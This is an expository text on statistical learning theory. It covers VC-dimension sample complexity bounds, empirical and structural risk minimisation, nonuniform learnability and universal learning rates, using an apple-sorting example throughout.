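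E L_n ≥ (V − 1)/(2n) × (1 − 1/n)^n,

which is about 0.18 (V − 1)/n. This needs n ≥ V − 1, so that the probabilities do not exceed 1 in total.

The same idea gives a minimum sample size. Let N(ε, δ) be the number of examples a learner needs to keep its error below ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, for every realizable distribution. The 1989 lower bound of Blumer and colleagues grows with V and with log(1/δ)/ε, but not with V/ε. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant (1989) proved that N is at least (V − 1)/(32ε) when ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. Devroye and Lugosi raised this to (V − 1)/(12ε) and relaxed the conditions to ε < 1/2 and δ ≤ 1/20. For half-spaces with 100 measurements, an error of 0.01 and 99 per cent confidence, the lower bound rises from 313 examples to 834.

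Noise makes learning harder still. Suppose that at each rare point the label is 1 with probability 1/2 + c or 1/2 − c, and a coin toss has decided which. As with the shallow wiggles of η, finding the direction takes about 1/c² examples at that point, and a wrong guess raises the error there by 2c. With n/V examples per point, a rule cannot reliably detect a bias of about √(V/n), so its excess error is of that order. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and later Simon, proved lower bounds of this kind. Devroye and Lugosi added the dependence on L_H. For every rule and every fixed L_H ≤ 1/4, some distribution gives

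E L_n − L_H ≥ √(L_H (V − 1)/(8n)) × (1 − 2/n)^(2n),

as long as n ≥ 2(V − 1)/L_H. A small L_H lowers the bound because noise can then affect only a small share of the cases.

### Why a finite VC dimension is enough

The obvious way to compete with the best classifier in H is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses a classifier in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. In the realizable setting, the chosen classifier fits all n examples, but it may do so by luck and have an error above ε. Any one classifier with an error above ε fits the whole sample with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. However, H may contain infinitely many such classifiers, and summing this bound over all of them then gives no useful limit on the probability that at least one fits the sample.

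A finite V helps because classifiers that label the same points identically can count as one. Let S(n) be the largest number of different labellings that H produces on any n points. A lemma usually credited to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to Sauer bounds it by

S(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, V) ≤ (n + 1)^V,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of n points.

The proof is by induction on the number of points, n. Removing the last point merges any two labellings that differ only there. S(n) is therefore at most the number of labellings of the other n − 1 points plus the number of merged pairs. If the merged labellings shatter a set, H shatters that set together with the removed point, so the merged labellings have VC dimension at most V − 1. Applying the bound for n − 1 points to both counts and adding the results using Pascal's rule gives the bound for n.

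The maximum number of labellings a class can produce on n points, S(n), either equals 2^n for every n or grows no faster than a power of n. Half-planes, for example, produce at most n² − n + 2 labellings, which for 100 points is 9,902 of about 10^30 possible labellings.

The count applies to finitely many points, whereas a classifier's error depends on the whole distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis bridged the gap with an imaginary second sample:

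1. Suppose some classifier in H fits all n examples but has an error above ε. On a second sample of n examples, it makes at least εn/2 mistakes with probability at least one half, provided εn > 2.
2. Pool the 2n examples and divide them at random into two halves. If a classifier makes m mistakes on the pool, the chance that all of them land in the second half is at most 2^(−m).
3. On the pool, H produces at most S(2n) different labellings, so a sum over S(2n) terms covers every classifier in H.

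For any classifier that ERM may return in the realizable setting, these steps give

P{L > ε} ≤ 2 S(2n) 2^(−εn/2).

If V is finite, S(2n) grows like a power of n while the last factor falls exponentially, so the error is at most of order (V log n)/n for every distribution. If V is infinite, S(2n) is 2^(2n) and the bound is useless.

In the agnostic setting even the best classifier makes mistakes, and the argument needs uniform convergence, which means that the share of mistakes on the sample must be close to the true error for all classifiers in H at once. Let Δ be the largest gap between sample error and true error over H. The classifier that ERM returns has a true error at most Δ above its sample error. Its sample error is no higher than the sample error of the best classifier in H, which is at most L_H + Δ. (If no classifier attains L_H, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) ERM's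 excess error is therefore at most 2Δ.

In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that P{Δ > ε} ≤ 4 S(2n) e^(−nε²/8), again with a second sample. In another paper of 1982, Devroye used a much larger second sample, which made n² points in all, and obtained

P{Δ > ε} ≤ 4 e^(4ε + 4ε²) S(n²) e^(−2nε²).

The last factor matches the one in Hoeffding's inequality for a single classifier. Both inequalities give an excess error of order √(V log n / n). Talagrand removed the logarithm in 1994.

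### The uniform dichotomy

The two halves of the argument together show that H allows uniform consistency if and only if V is finite. This holds in both the realizable and the agnostic setting, subject to technical measurability conditions. Many textbooks and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) call the equivalence between finite V and PAC learnability the "fundamental theorem of statistical learning". The 2026 paper attributes the theorem to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to Blumer and colleagues.

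| VC dimension of H | Worst expected error, realizable | Worst expected excess error, agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | of order V/n | of order √(V/n) |
| Infinite | at least 1/2 − ε for every n and ε > 0 | at least 1/2 − ε for every n and ε > 0 |

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) describes the agnostic column as a dichotomy, because no class has a worst-case excess error that tends to zero more slowly than 1/√n. The table covers problems with two labels and the worst case over all distributions. Some classes with infinite V still allow fast convergence under each fixed distribution, and problems with more labels need other dimensions.

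Achieving an excess error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (V + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting (summarised in Zou, 2026, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*). Halving ε therefore doubles the sample size in the realizable setting and quadruples it in the agnostic one.

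### Removing the logarithm

In the realizable setting, the bound for ERM exceeds V/n by a logarithmic factor. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) notes that this factor is unavoidable, because ERM may select a poor classifier from those that fit the training data.

For example, suppose there are 1,600 equally common kinds of apple, none of them rotten, and H contains every classifier that labels at most three kinds rotten, so V = 3. A sample of 10,000 apples misses about three kinds on average. In the worst case, ERM labels up to three of the missing kinds rotten, and its expected error is about 0.0015, although V/n is 0.0003.

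Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's prediction rule, based on the one-inclusion graph, has expected error at most V/n. The graph's nodes are the labellings that H produces on the n sample points and the new case, and its edges join labellings that differ at a single point. The edges can be directed so that at most V of them leave any node. The known labels leave either one possible node, which gives the new label, or the two ends of an edge, in which case the rule predicts the label at the end to which the edge points. If each of the n + 1 points in turn is treated as the new case, the rule is wrong at most V times, so its expected error is at most V/(n + 1).

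A small average error does not exclude a high error on a few samples. Steve Hanneke's learner of 2016 was the first to reach the optimal order for every confidence level δ. It trains ERM on many overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. According to *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), it uses about n^0.79 parts, or roughly 1,500 for 10,000 examples. Kasper Green Larsen showed in 2023 that bagging, which trains ERM on random resamples, needs a number of votes that grows only logarithmically. Three votes turn out to be enough. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, split the sample into three equal blocks, fit one classifier in H to each, and let the three vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

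10^7 × (V + log(1/δ))/n.

The voting rule may return a classifier outside H, since a majority of three half-planes is usually not a half-plane.

In the agnostic setting, ERM has the optimal order √(V/n) as long as L_H is not close to zero. Between that case and the realizable one, its known bound contains extra logarithmic factors. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, extend the one-inclusion graph to all labellings, including those that H cannot produce. For every L_H and every δ up to 1/2, their learner has an excess error of at most

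7 × 10^8 × (√(L_H (V + log(1/δ))/n) + (V + log(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, and it does not need to know L_H or δ. Up to the constant, this matches lower bounds that go back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, so the order of the optimal error is now known for every value of L_H.

These bounds allow noisy labels. When the measurements determine every label, a smaller sample may suffice, even if the perfect classifier lies outside H. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, show that this depends on the diameter of H, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its classifiers disagree. The class of firmness cut-offs has infinite diameter, because two cut-offs can disagree on infinitely many inputs. For classes of infinite diameter, Ben-David and Urner had proved in 2014 that the sample must still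 grow like 1/ε². If there are a huge number of kinds of input and a biased coin fixes the label of each kind in advance, the labels look like noise to a learner that rarely sees the same kind twice. If the diameter K is finite, the learner can gain by memorising labels. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues reduce the sufficient sample size from order K/ε to order K^(1/3)/ε, for fixed V and δ and up to logarithmic factors, and construct classes that need a sample of this size.

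### Half-planes in numbers

For half-planes, V = 3 and S(n) = n² − n + 2, so the packer can evaluate the bounds exactly. The agnostic rows assume that the best line mislabels 10 per cent of the apples.

| Bound for half-planes | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable: lower bound on worst expected error, any rule | 0.00037 | 0.000037 | 0.00000037 |
| Realizable: upper bound on expected error, one-inclusion graph | 0.0030 | 0.00030 | 0.0000030 |
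| Realizable: upper bound on error, ERM, 95% confidence | 0.055 | 0.0068 | 0.000094 |
| Agnostic: lower bound on worst expected excess, any rule | 0.000091 | 0.000029 | 0.0000029 |
| Agnostic: upper bound on excess, ERM, 95% confidence | 0.26 | 0.091 | 0.011 |

In the realizable setting, the lower bound and the one-inclusion bound differ by a factor of about eight at every sample size. The agnostic bounds are much further apart because the factor (1 − 2/n)^(2n) shrinks the lower bound by a factor of more than 50, and the upper bound contains a logarithm that a finer analysis removes. At n = 10,000, the order of magnitude √(L_H V/n) is 0.0055, between the two bounds. The upper bound uses Devroye's 1982 inequality. The 1971 inequality would give 0.28 at the same n, about three times as much.

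A bound of optimal order can also be too loose to be useful. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence in the realizable setting, the bound for ERM requires about 6,500 apples and the bound for three votes about 6 billion. The bound for three votes becomes smaller than the ERM bound only when the sample size has more than four million digits. It is this loose because of the constant 10^7 in the proof, and the vote itself may do far better.

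Extra measurements increase the number of apples needed much less here than they did under smoothness assumptions. With ten measurements, half-spaces have V = 11, and halving the agnostic bound of order √(V/n) takes four times as many apples. Under a Hölder condition with β = 1 and no margin condition, it took 4,096 times as many. But the half-space bound limits only the excess over the error of the best half-space, whereas the Hölder bound limits the excess over the Bayes error. If very soft and very firm apples are rotten and those in between are sound, every line in the plane of weight and firmness may mislabel a large share of the crop, and more examples will not reduce that share.

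## Classes built from countably many learnable pieces

Suppose the packer believes that rot occurs in some ranges of firmness but doesn't know how many. Let H_k contain the classifiers that label an apple rotten if its firmness falls in one of at most k ranges. This class has V = 2k, so for each k one sample size is enough for every orchard. But if k is too small, every classifier in H_k may be poor. The union of all the H_k has infinite V, so it is not uniformly learnable.

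A weaker guarantee holds for the union. The number of apples the packer needs depends on how many ranges the target has, but not on the orchard.

### Sample sizes that depend on the target

A class H is nonuniformly learnable if some learner has, for every tolerance ε, every failure probability δ and every classifier h in H, a sample size N(ε, δ, h) such that for all n ≥ N and every distribution of (X, Y),

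L_n ≤ L(h) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the agnostic setting, uniform learning requires a single sample size N for all h, while universal consistency lets N depend on both h and the distribution. Nonuniform learning lies between the two, because N may depend on h but not on the distribution. It neither implies nor follows from learning at a universal rate, where constants depend on the distribution. In the realizable version of nonuniform learning, h labels every example correctly, and N(ε, δ, h) must work for every distribution of X.

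Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, traces the idea to Benedek and Itai, whose paper *Nonuniform Learnability* appeared in its final form in 1994. Their theorem states:

A class is nonuniformly learnable if and only if it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension.

"Countable" means that the pieces fit in a numbered list H_1, H_2, and so on, which may be infinite.

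If H has a nonuniform learner, then H is a countable union of classes with finite V. To prove this, let H_N contain every h in H for which N examples are enough to bring the learner's error within 0.1 of L(h) with probability at least 0.9. Every h in H belongs to some H_N. If a classifier in H_N labels all examples correctly, the learner's expected error after N examples is at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. But if H_N had infinite V, then by the fixed-sample theorem the expected error would be close to one half for some distribution that a classifier in H_N labels correctly. So every H_N has finite V. The converse requires a learner that works for any countable union of classes with finite V.

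*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* extends the same idea to online learning, where the learner predicts labels one at a time and the bound on its errors may depend on the target. The paper presents this as a generalisation of Benedek and Itai's notion.

### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced a learner called structural risk minimisation (SRM) in 1974. It takes a list of classes H_1, H_2, … with finite VC dimensions V_1, V_2, …. The classes are usually nested, so each contains the one before. Before seeing the data, the user gives each class a positive weight w_k, and the weights sum to 1.

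For a single class H_k, the sample error L̂(h) is within c√((V_k + ln(1/δ))/n) of the true error for all h in H_k at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, where c is a fixed constant. SRM needs such a bound for all the classes together, so it divides the failure probability among them and allows H_k a share w_k δ. The shares add up to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the sample error of every classifier in every H_k is within

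pen_k(n) = c√((V_k + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ))/n)

of its true error. SRM returns the classifier that minimises L̂(h) + pen_k(n), using the smallest penalty for a classifier that belongs to several classes.

Let ĥ be the classifier that SRM returns, and let h be any classifier in any H_k. The true error of ĥ is at most its sample error plus its penalty. This sum is at most L̂(h) + pen_k(n), because ĥ minimises it. Since L̂(h) is at most L(h) + pen_k(n), we get

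L_n ≤ L(h) + 2 pen_k(n).

For a fixed h, the penalty tends to zero at a rate that does not depend on the distribution, which proves the other half of the theorem.

An infinite list cannot have equal positive weights that sum to 1, so the packer has to favour some classes over others. Choosing w_k = 6/(π²k²) adds little to the sample size in the guarantee. For ten firmness ranges, V_k is 20 and ln(1/w_k) is 5.1. For 1,000 ranges, V_k is 2,000 and ln(1/w_k) is 14.3. At 95 per cent confidence, not knowing the number of ranges in advance therefore raises the sample size by about 22 per cent for ten ranges and by less than 1 per cent for 1,000. With w_k = 2^(−k), ln(1/w_k) would be 693 for 1,000 ranges. Under either choice, the weights tend to zero, so the penalties eventually exceed the best score found so far, and SRM only has to search finitely many classes.

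ERM over the whole union does not work. Sterkenburg proves that ERM cannot nonuniformly learn any class of infinite VC dimension. For any classifier h in the class, the proof makes X uniform over 2n points that the class shatters, and each label agrees with h with probability 2/3. ERM then copies the label of every point that appears exactly once, including the wrong labels. For all large n, its error exceeds L(h) by at least 1/48 with probability above 1/45. These constants are loose, since the points that appear exactly once add about 0.034 to the average error, however large n is. They make up about 30 per cent of the points, a third of them have the wrong label, and copying a wrong label raises the error at that point by 1/3.

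### Finite sets of positive integers

Suppose the packer numbers the kinds of apple 1, 2, 3, and so on without end. A classifier is then a set of positive integers, the numbers of the kinds it labels rotten.

The sets with at most k members form a class with V = k, since they can produce every labelling of k kinds but cannot label k + 1 kinds all rotten. The union of these classes over all k is the class of all finite sets. This class shatters every finite set of kinds, so its V is infinite and it is not uniformly learnable. It is still nonuniformly learnable, because it is a countable union of classes with finite V.

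The finite sets are countable, so SRM can also treat each one as its own class. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a set of weight w the penalty √((ln(1/w) + ln(2/δ))/(2n)). The empty set can have weight 1/2, and each set with largest member m can have weight 4^(−m). There are 2^(m−1) sets with largest member m, so their total weight is 2^(−m−1), and all the weights sum to 1.

These weights give sample sizes that keep the error within 0.1 of the target's error with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the distribution:

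| Largest kind in the target set | Examples sufficient, any labels | Examples sufficient, target makes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,500 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 278,000 | 13,900 |
| 1 million | 277 million | 13.9 million |

The last column is for a learner that returns the highest-weight set that fits every example. If the target has weight w, the returned set is one of at most 1/w sets with weight at least w. The chance that any of these sets has error above ε but still fits all n examples is at most (1 − ε)^n/w, which is below δ once n reaches (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

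### The class of all sets

The class of all sets of positive integers is not a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* outlines a proof by diagonal argument.

A countable union of classes with finite VC dimension cannot contain every labelling of the positive integers. Let H_1, H_2, … be classes with finite VC dimensions V_1, V_2, …, and divide the positive integers into consecutive blocks, the k-th of which has V_k + 1 members. H_k cannot shatter the k-th block, so there is a labelling of that block that no member of H_k produces. Joining one such labelling for each block gives a labelling f of all the positive integers. For every k, f differs from each member of H_k somewhere on the k-th block, so f belongs to none of the classes.

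For example, if H_k contains the sets with at most k members, the blocks are {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8, 9} and so on. Labelling every integer in every block rotten gives the set of all positive integers, which is infinite and so belongs to no H_k. If each H_k contains a single set, then V_k = 0, every block has one member, and the argument becomes Georg Cantor's proof that the sets of positive integers cannot be put in a numbered list.

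The same argument applies to any class that shatters an infinite set, including the class of all classifiers on any infinite domain. Devroye's limit on uniform learning therefore has a counterpart for nonuniform learning. The bad labelling can change with n in the fixed-sample theorem, but here each learner has one labelling of the positive integers that is bad for infinitely many n. For each such n, some distribution of X, which can depend on n, gives the learner an error above 0.1 on that labelling with probability above 0.1.

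### Approximating a classifier without containing it

SRM can still be universally consistent even if the union of the classes H_k does not contain the Bayes classifier. Gábor Lugosi and Kenneth Zeger showed in 1996 that it is enough for the classes to contain, under every distribution, classifiers whose errors come arbitrarily close to the Bayes error L*.

The guarantee for SRM explains why. Given a distribution and a tolerance ε, choose a classifier h in some H_k with L(h) ≤ L* + ε. If SRM uses δ = 1/n, then

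E L_n − L* ≤ ε + 2 pen_k(n) + 1/n.

The last two terms tend to zero, and ε can be as small as we like. However, the k required for a given ε depends on the distribution, and no bound on k holds for all distributions. The slow-rate theorem therefore applies to SRM, as to every other rule.

Finite sets of positive integers illustrate this. If A is an infinite set, the finite set of its members up to m differs from A only beyond m. Using the finite set instead of A therefore adds at most T_m to the error, where T_m is the probability of the integers beyond m and tends to zero as m grows. SRM over the finite sets is therefore universally consistent on the positive integers, even though the union of its classes contains no infinite set. When T_m shrinks slowly, so does the bound on SRM's error. If integer i has probability proportional to 1/(i ln² i), taking m near n/ln² n gives a bound of order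 1/ln n. No rule can guarantee a better order for every labelling of the integers under this distribution.

Consistency alone is a weak reason to use SRM, because a rule that memorises labels is also universally consistent on the positive integers. *Understanding Machine Learning* objects that such a rule does not generalise to unseen cases. When the Bayes classifier belongs to some H_k, SRM also guarantees an excess error of at most 2 pen_k(n) with probability at least 1 − δ, without prior knowledge of k.

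### What this justifies about simplicity

Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer simple hypotheses. SRM appears to support it, because a classifier from a richer class must fit the sample better to make up for its larger penalty. But the theory does not determine which classifiers count as simple.

One way to choose the weights is to write each classifier as a string of zeros and ones, in a code where no string is the beginning of another, and give a string of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ). These weights sum to at most 1, and shorter strings get larger weights and therefore smaller penalties. The strings could be computer programs. For a 1,000-bit program, about 140,000 examples suffice for a tolerance of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, although searching all programs of that length would be impractically slow. *Understanding Machine Learning* points out that the same classifier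 could have a string of length 3 in one language and 100,000 in another. The guarantee holds for either language, provided that the learner chooses it before seeing the data.

In the table above, the set of kinds 1 to 1 million needs 277 million examples. A packer who suspects this set can give it weight 1/2 and halve all the other weights. This change alone reduces the number needed for the set to about 880, while every other target needs only about 140 more than before. However, the packer cannot give weight 1/2 to a set after finding that it fits the data perfectly, because the probability bound covers only weights fixed beforehand.

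This raises a charge of circularity, which Sterkenburg connects with the philosopher John Norton. If SRM does well only when the target comes early in the ordering, preferring simplicity seems just to assume that the world is simple in the chosen sense. Sterkenburg replies that the preference can be a good strategy without that assumption, because the learner gains much if the ordering suits the problem and loses little otherwise.

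Sterkenburg's example has 100 nested classes with V_k = k and equal weights, which add ln 100, or about 4.6, to each V_k. If the best classifier lies in the 25th class, SRM's bound on the excess error at 95 per cent confidence is 44 per cent smaller than ERM's bound for the largest class. SRM's bound is smaller if the best classifier lies in any of the first 95 classes, and about 2 per cent larger if it lies in the last. These are upper bounds, so they do not show that SRM's actual error is lower. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi (2002), in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, note that penalties valid for every distribution may be too conservative for a particular distribution, which led researchers to compute penalties from the data instead.

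A small loss is not reassuring if ERM's bound was already too weak to be useful. Sterkenburg therefore adds a second argument, that SRM also lets the packer judge how far to trust the result. When SRM picks a classifier from an early class, the penalty is small and the sample error is close to the true error. The packer can then take a low sample error as a sign of success and a high one as a reason to try another list of classes. If SRM picks from a late class, that also suggests that the ordering was poor.

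This second argument is weaker when the packer can set apples aside for testing. The packer can then directly measure the error of any classifier, however complicated, and use the test apples to choose among the results of ERM on many classes without penalizing complexity. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia describe this as the usual practical solution. Sterkenburg acknowledges that no theorem rules out similar guarantees for methods other than SRM, and leaves open whether cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the sample and tests on the rest, has such guarantees.

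## Rates for a fixed distribution: exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow

Uniform and nonuniform learning both give sample sizes that hold for every distribution. A packer who buys from one orchard for years may care more about how fast the error falls for that orchard's distribution, even if nobody can tell in advance when it will start to fall. Devroye's slow-rate theorem shows that no rate can be guaranteed for the class of all classifiers. Smaller classes may allow a guaranteed rate, but the VC dimension does not determine which ones do.

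A class H is learnable at the universal rate R if there is a learner such that, for every realizable distribution, E L_n ≤ C × R(cn) for all n, where the constants C, c > 0 may depend on the distribution. The rate is optimal if, in addition, for every learner there are a single realizable distribution and constants C, c > 0 such that E L_n ≥ C × R(cn) for infinitely many n. If this lower bound holds for every R that tends to zero, H requires arbitrarily slow rates. The constant c matters mainly for exponential rates, where "rate e^(−n)" covers e^(−cn) for every c > 0.

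### Finite classes and cut-offs

Finite classes are the easiest case. Under a given distribution, let ε be the smallest error among the classifiers in H that make any errors. Each of these fits n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so a learner that returns any classifier in H that fits the sample has

E L_n ≤ |H| × (1 − ε)^n,

where |H| is the number of classifiers in H. With 1,000 classifiers and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.043 after 1,000 examples and below 0.000002 after 2,000. The worst case over all distributions still falls no faster than about 1/n, because ε can be arbitrarily small.

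No learner can achieve a rate faster than exponential if H has at least three classifiers. Bousquet and colleagues give a short proof, which they credit to Dale Schuurmans. Two of the classifiers must agree at some point x and disagree at another point x′. If each point has probability 1/2, all n sample points are x with probability 2^(−n), and the learner can then only guess the label of x′. For one of the two possible labels, the expected error is at least 2^(−n−2) for infinitely many n.

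Some infinite classes also have exponential rates. Suppose the packer's machine reports firmness as a whole number with no upper limit, and H contains the firmness cut-offs. The packer calls an apple sound if it is at least as firm as the softest sound apple in the sample, and rotten otherwise. The sound apples in the orchard have a lowest firmness reading, which occurs with some probability p. Once the sample includes that reading, the rule makes no errors, so E L_n ≤ (1 − p)^n.

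If firmness can be any real number in a range, there is no lowest sound reading. A gap always remains between the true cut-off and the softest sound apple in the sample, and it contains about 1/n of the crop on average. The table compares this case with a scale of 100,000 equally common readings:

| Number of examples n | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error, 100,000 readings | 0.00099 | 0.000095 | 0.0000058 | 0.00000000045 |
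| Expected error, continuous readings | 0.0010 | 0.00010 | 0.000010 | 0.0000010 |

The coarser scale makes almost no difference until the sample is about as large as the number of possible readings. So a packer with a moderate sample can't rely on an exponential universal rate.

### Two partial answers from the 1990s

Schuurmans asked in 1997 which classes allow exponential rates, and answered this for chains. A chain is a class in which, for any two classifiers, one labels as 1 everything that the other does. Cut-offs form a chain, because a higher cut-off labels as rotten every apple that a lower one does. As Bousquet and colleagues recount, Schuurmans found that a chain is learnable at an exponential rate exactly when it has no infinite subset in which a third member lies between any two. Real cut-offs have such a subset, because there is always another cut-off between any two, but whole-number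 cut-offs do not, because only finitely many lie between any two. For chains with such a subset, Schuurmans showed that no learner achieves a rate of 1/n^(1+ε) for any ε > 0, and sharpened this to 1/n under extra conditions.

Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, looked for classes where the worst-case bound of order V/n already describes a fixed distribution. Their basic example has k varieties of apple, each with its own firmness cut-off between 0 and 1, so V = k. Varieties are equally common, and firmness is uniform within each. For every learner and every ε > 0, there is one choice of the k cut-offs for which

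E L_n > (1 − ε) × k/(2n) for infinitely many n.

The one-inclusion graph rule has an error of at most k/n for every distribution, so the two bounds differ only by a factor of about two. Knowing the distribution of X does not help the learner, because that distribution is uniform no matter which learner is used.

The proof draws the k cut-offs at random. A new apple has two nearest neighbours of the same variety in the sample, one softer and one firmer. If the cut-off lies between these neighbours, their labels do not show which side of the new apple it is on. The learner's average error is therefore at least the average distance from the new apple to the closer neighbour, which is about k/(2n).

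A large average error over random targets does not guarantee that any one target is bad for infinitely many n. Antos and Lugosi show this with the classifiers that assign label 1 to a single positive integer. If integer i has probability proportional to 1/(i ln² i), and the target is drawn from the same distribution, every learner's average error is at least a constant times 1/(n + 2)^(5/2). Yet a learner that memorises the first positive example it sees has an exponentially small error for each fixed target. The average falls slowly only because increasingly rare targets dominate it as n grows. With the k cut-offs, no target contributes more than about four times the average, which lets the proof find a single bad target.

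The bound carries over to any class that contains a copy of the k cut-offs. The working-paper version, *Strong minimax lower bounds for learning* (1997), lists k for several classes. With d measurements, k is d for half-spaces, 2d for boxes, d + 1 for balls, and md for both convex polyhedra with m faces and neural networks with m threshold units in one hidden layer.

These lower bounds assume that the examples are random. Hanneke showed in 2012 that if the packer can choose which apples to cut open, the error can fall faster than 1/n, where n is the number of apples cut, for every realizable distribution and every class with finite V.

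### Two kinds of tree

Bousquet and colleagues proved that, under a mild measurability condition, the optimal rate in the realizable setting for any class with at least three classifiers is e^(−n), 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. No such class has an optimal rate of, say, 1/n² or 1/√n. The rate depends on which of two kinds of infinite tree the class has, if any.

A Littlestone tree, named after Nick Littlestone, has a point at each node and two branches below it, one for each label. Every finite path from the root must agree with some classifier in H. Here are the first three levels of such a tree for cut-offs on a firmness scale from 0 to 8:

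| First point | Its label | Second point | Its label | Third point | Cut-offs that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | sound | 2 | sound | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 4 | sound | 2 | rotten | 3 | above 2, up to 4 |
| 4 | rotten | 6 | sound | 5 | above 4, up to 6 |
| 4 | rotten | 6 | rotten | 7 | above 6 |

With real cut-offs, the halving can continue forever, so the class has an infinite Littlestone tree. The class with whole-number cut-offs has no infinite tree, because labelling any root reading x "sound" leaves only the cut-offs up to x, and a finite class can support only finitely many levels. It does have finite trees of every depth, since a larger reading at the root allows a deeper tree.

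In a Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone (VCL) tree, the root contains one point, each node on the next level contains two, each node on the level after that contains three, and so on. Each node has a branch for every labelling of its points, and every finite path must again agree with some classifier in H.

A VCL tree for firmness ranges must end after two levels. The root can be 5. If 5 is rotten, the next node can be {4, 6}, because ranges containing 5 can include or exclude each of these points. If 5 is sound, the next node can be {6, 7}. A third level would need three points that the ranges can label in all eight ways, but firmness ranges have V = 2. In general, a class with finite V has no infinite VCL tree. The class of all sets of positive integers has one, with nodes {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on along every path.

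| Infinite Littlestone tree | Infinite VCL tree | Optimal rate, realizable distributions |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | e^(−n) |
| Yes | No | 1/n |
| Yes | Yes | Arbitrarily slow |

The fourth combination cannot occur, because keeping one point from each node of an infinite VCL tree gives an infinite Littlestone tree.

### Learning from a game

The learner for the exponential case comes from a game between two players. In each round, the adversary names a point and the labeller gives it a label. The labeller wins as soon as no classifier in H fits all the labels so far, and the adversary wins if this never happens. An infinite Littlestone tree is a winning strategy for the adversary because it gives the next point to name after any sequence of labels. Gale and Stewart proved in 1953 that one player has a winning strategy in any game where one side's win is always settled after finitely many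 rounds. If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, the labeller has the winning strategy.

A learner can go through the examples in order and predict the opposite of the label that the labeller's strategy would give. The game advances by one round only when the prediction is wrong, since the true label is then the strategy's label. The labeller can never win, because some classifier in H always fits the true labels. The learner therefore makes only finitely many mistakes.

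For whole-number cut-offs, the labeller can start by calling the point sound and from then on choose whichever label fits fewer of the remaining cut-offs. So the learner predicts "rotten" until it meets a sound apple. If that apple has reading 1,000, the learner can make at most nine more mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining cut-offs.

With random examples, the probability that this learner has reached a perfect classifier after t examples tends to one as t grows, but possibly very slowly. Taking a majority vote makes the rate exponential. Suppose t* examples are enough for a perfect classifier with probability at least 3/4. The packer divides the sample into batches of t*, trains a classifier on each and lets them vote. The vote can be wrong only if at least half of the batches fail to produce a perfect classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability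 at most e^(−m/8) for m batches, or about 4 in a million for 100 batches.

The right batch size, t*, depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner sets aside half of the data to choose it. It picks the smallest size at which fewer than a quarter of the classifiers trained on batches of that size make any mistake on the reserved half. The probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the sample size, so the learner's error rate remains exponential.

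When H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, a learner is not guaranteed to reach a perfect classifier. Bousquet and colleagues use another game, in which the adversary names one point in the first round, two in the second, and so on, and the labeller answers with a label for each. The labeller's winning strategy again leads to a learner that runs through the examples and, after finitely many steps, settles on a number k and one forbidden pattern of labels for each sequence of k points. From then on, no forbidden pattern appears in the data.

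From then on the problem resembles learning a class with VC dimension below k, because no k points can have all 2^k labellings. The one-inclusion graph rule uses only the possible labellings of the sample points and the new case, so it still applies, with error below k/n. As before, the learner uses batches and a vote. The final bound is C/n, where C depends on the distribution because k can.

### Walking down a random branch

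Devroye's proofs randomise only the labels and keep the distribution of X the same for every labelling. The lower bounds for trees also randomise the inputs.

A random path starts at the root of an infinite Littlestone tree and follows a branch chosen by a coin toss at each node. The distribution gives the root probability 1/2, the second point on the path 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, and each point's label is the direction the path takes there. For real cut-offs on a firmness scale from 0 to 8, half of all apples have firmness 4, a quarter have firmness 2 or 6, depending on the first toss, and the firmness values of the rest converge to the true cut-off.

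The deepest of n examples typically lies at a depth of about log₂ n. If the new case lies deeper than every example, its label is a coin toss independent of the sample. The argument has to exclude examples further down the path because their positions would reveal which way the path turned. The new case lies at a given depth just beyond log₂ n with probability of order 1/n, and with probability at least one half, no example lies at that depth or deeper. The average error over paths is therefore at least 1/(32n). A limit argument, again using the fact that no path contributes much more than the average, then finds one path with an error above 1/(32n) for infinitely many n. So a class that is not learnable at an exponential rate is not learnable faster than 1/n.

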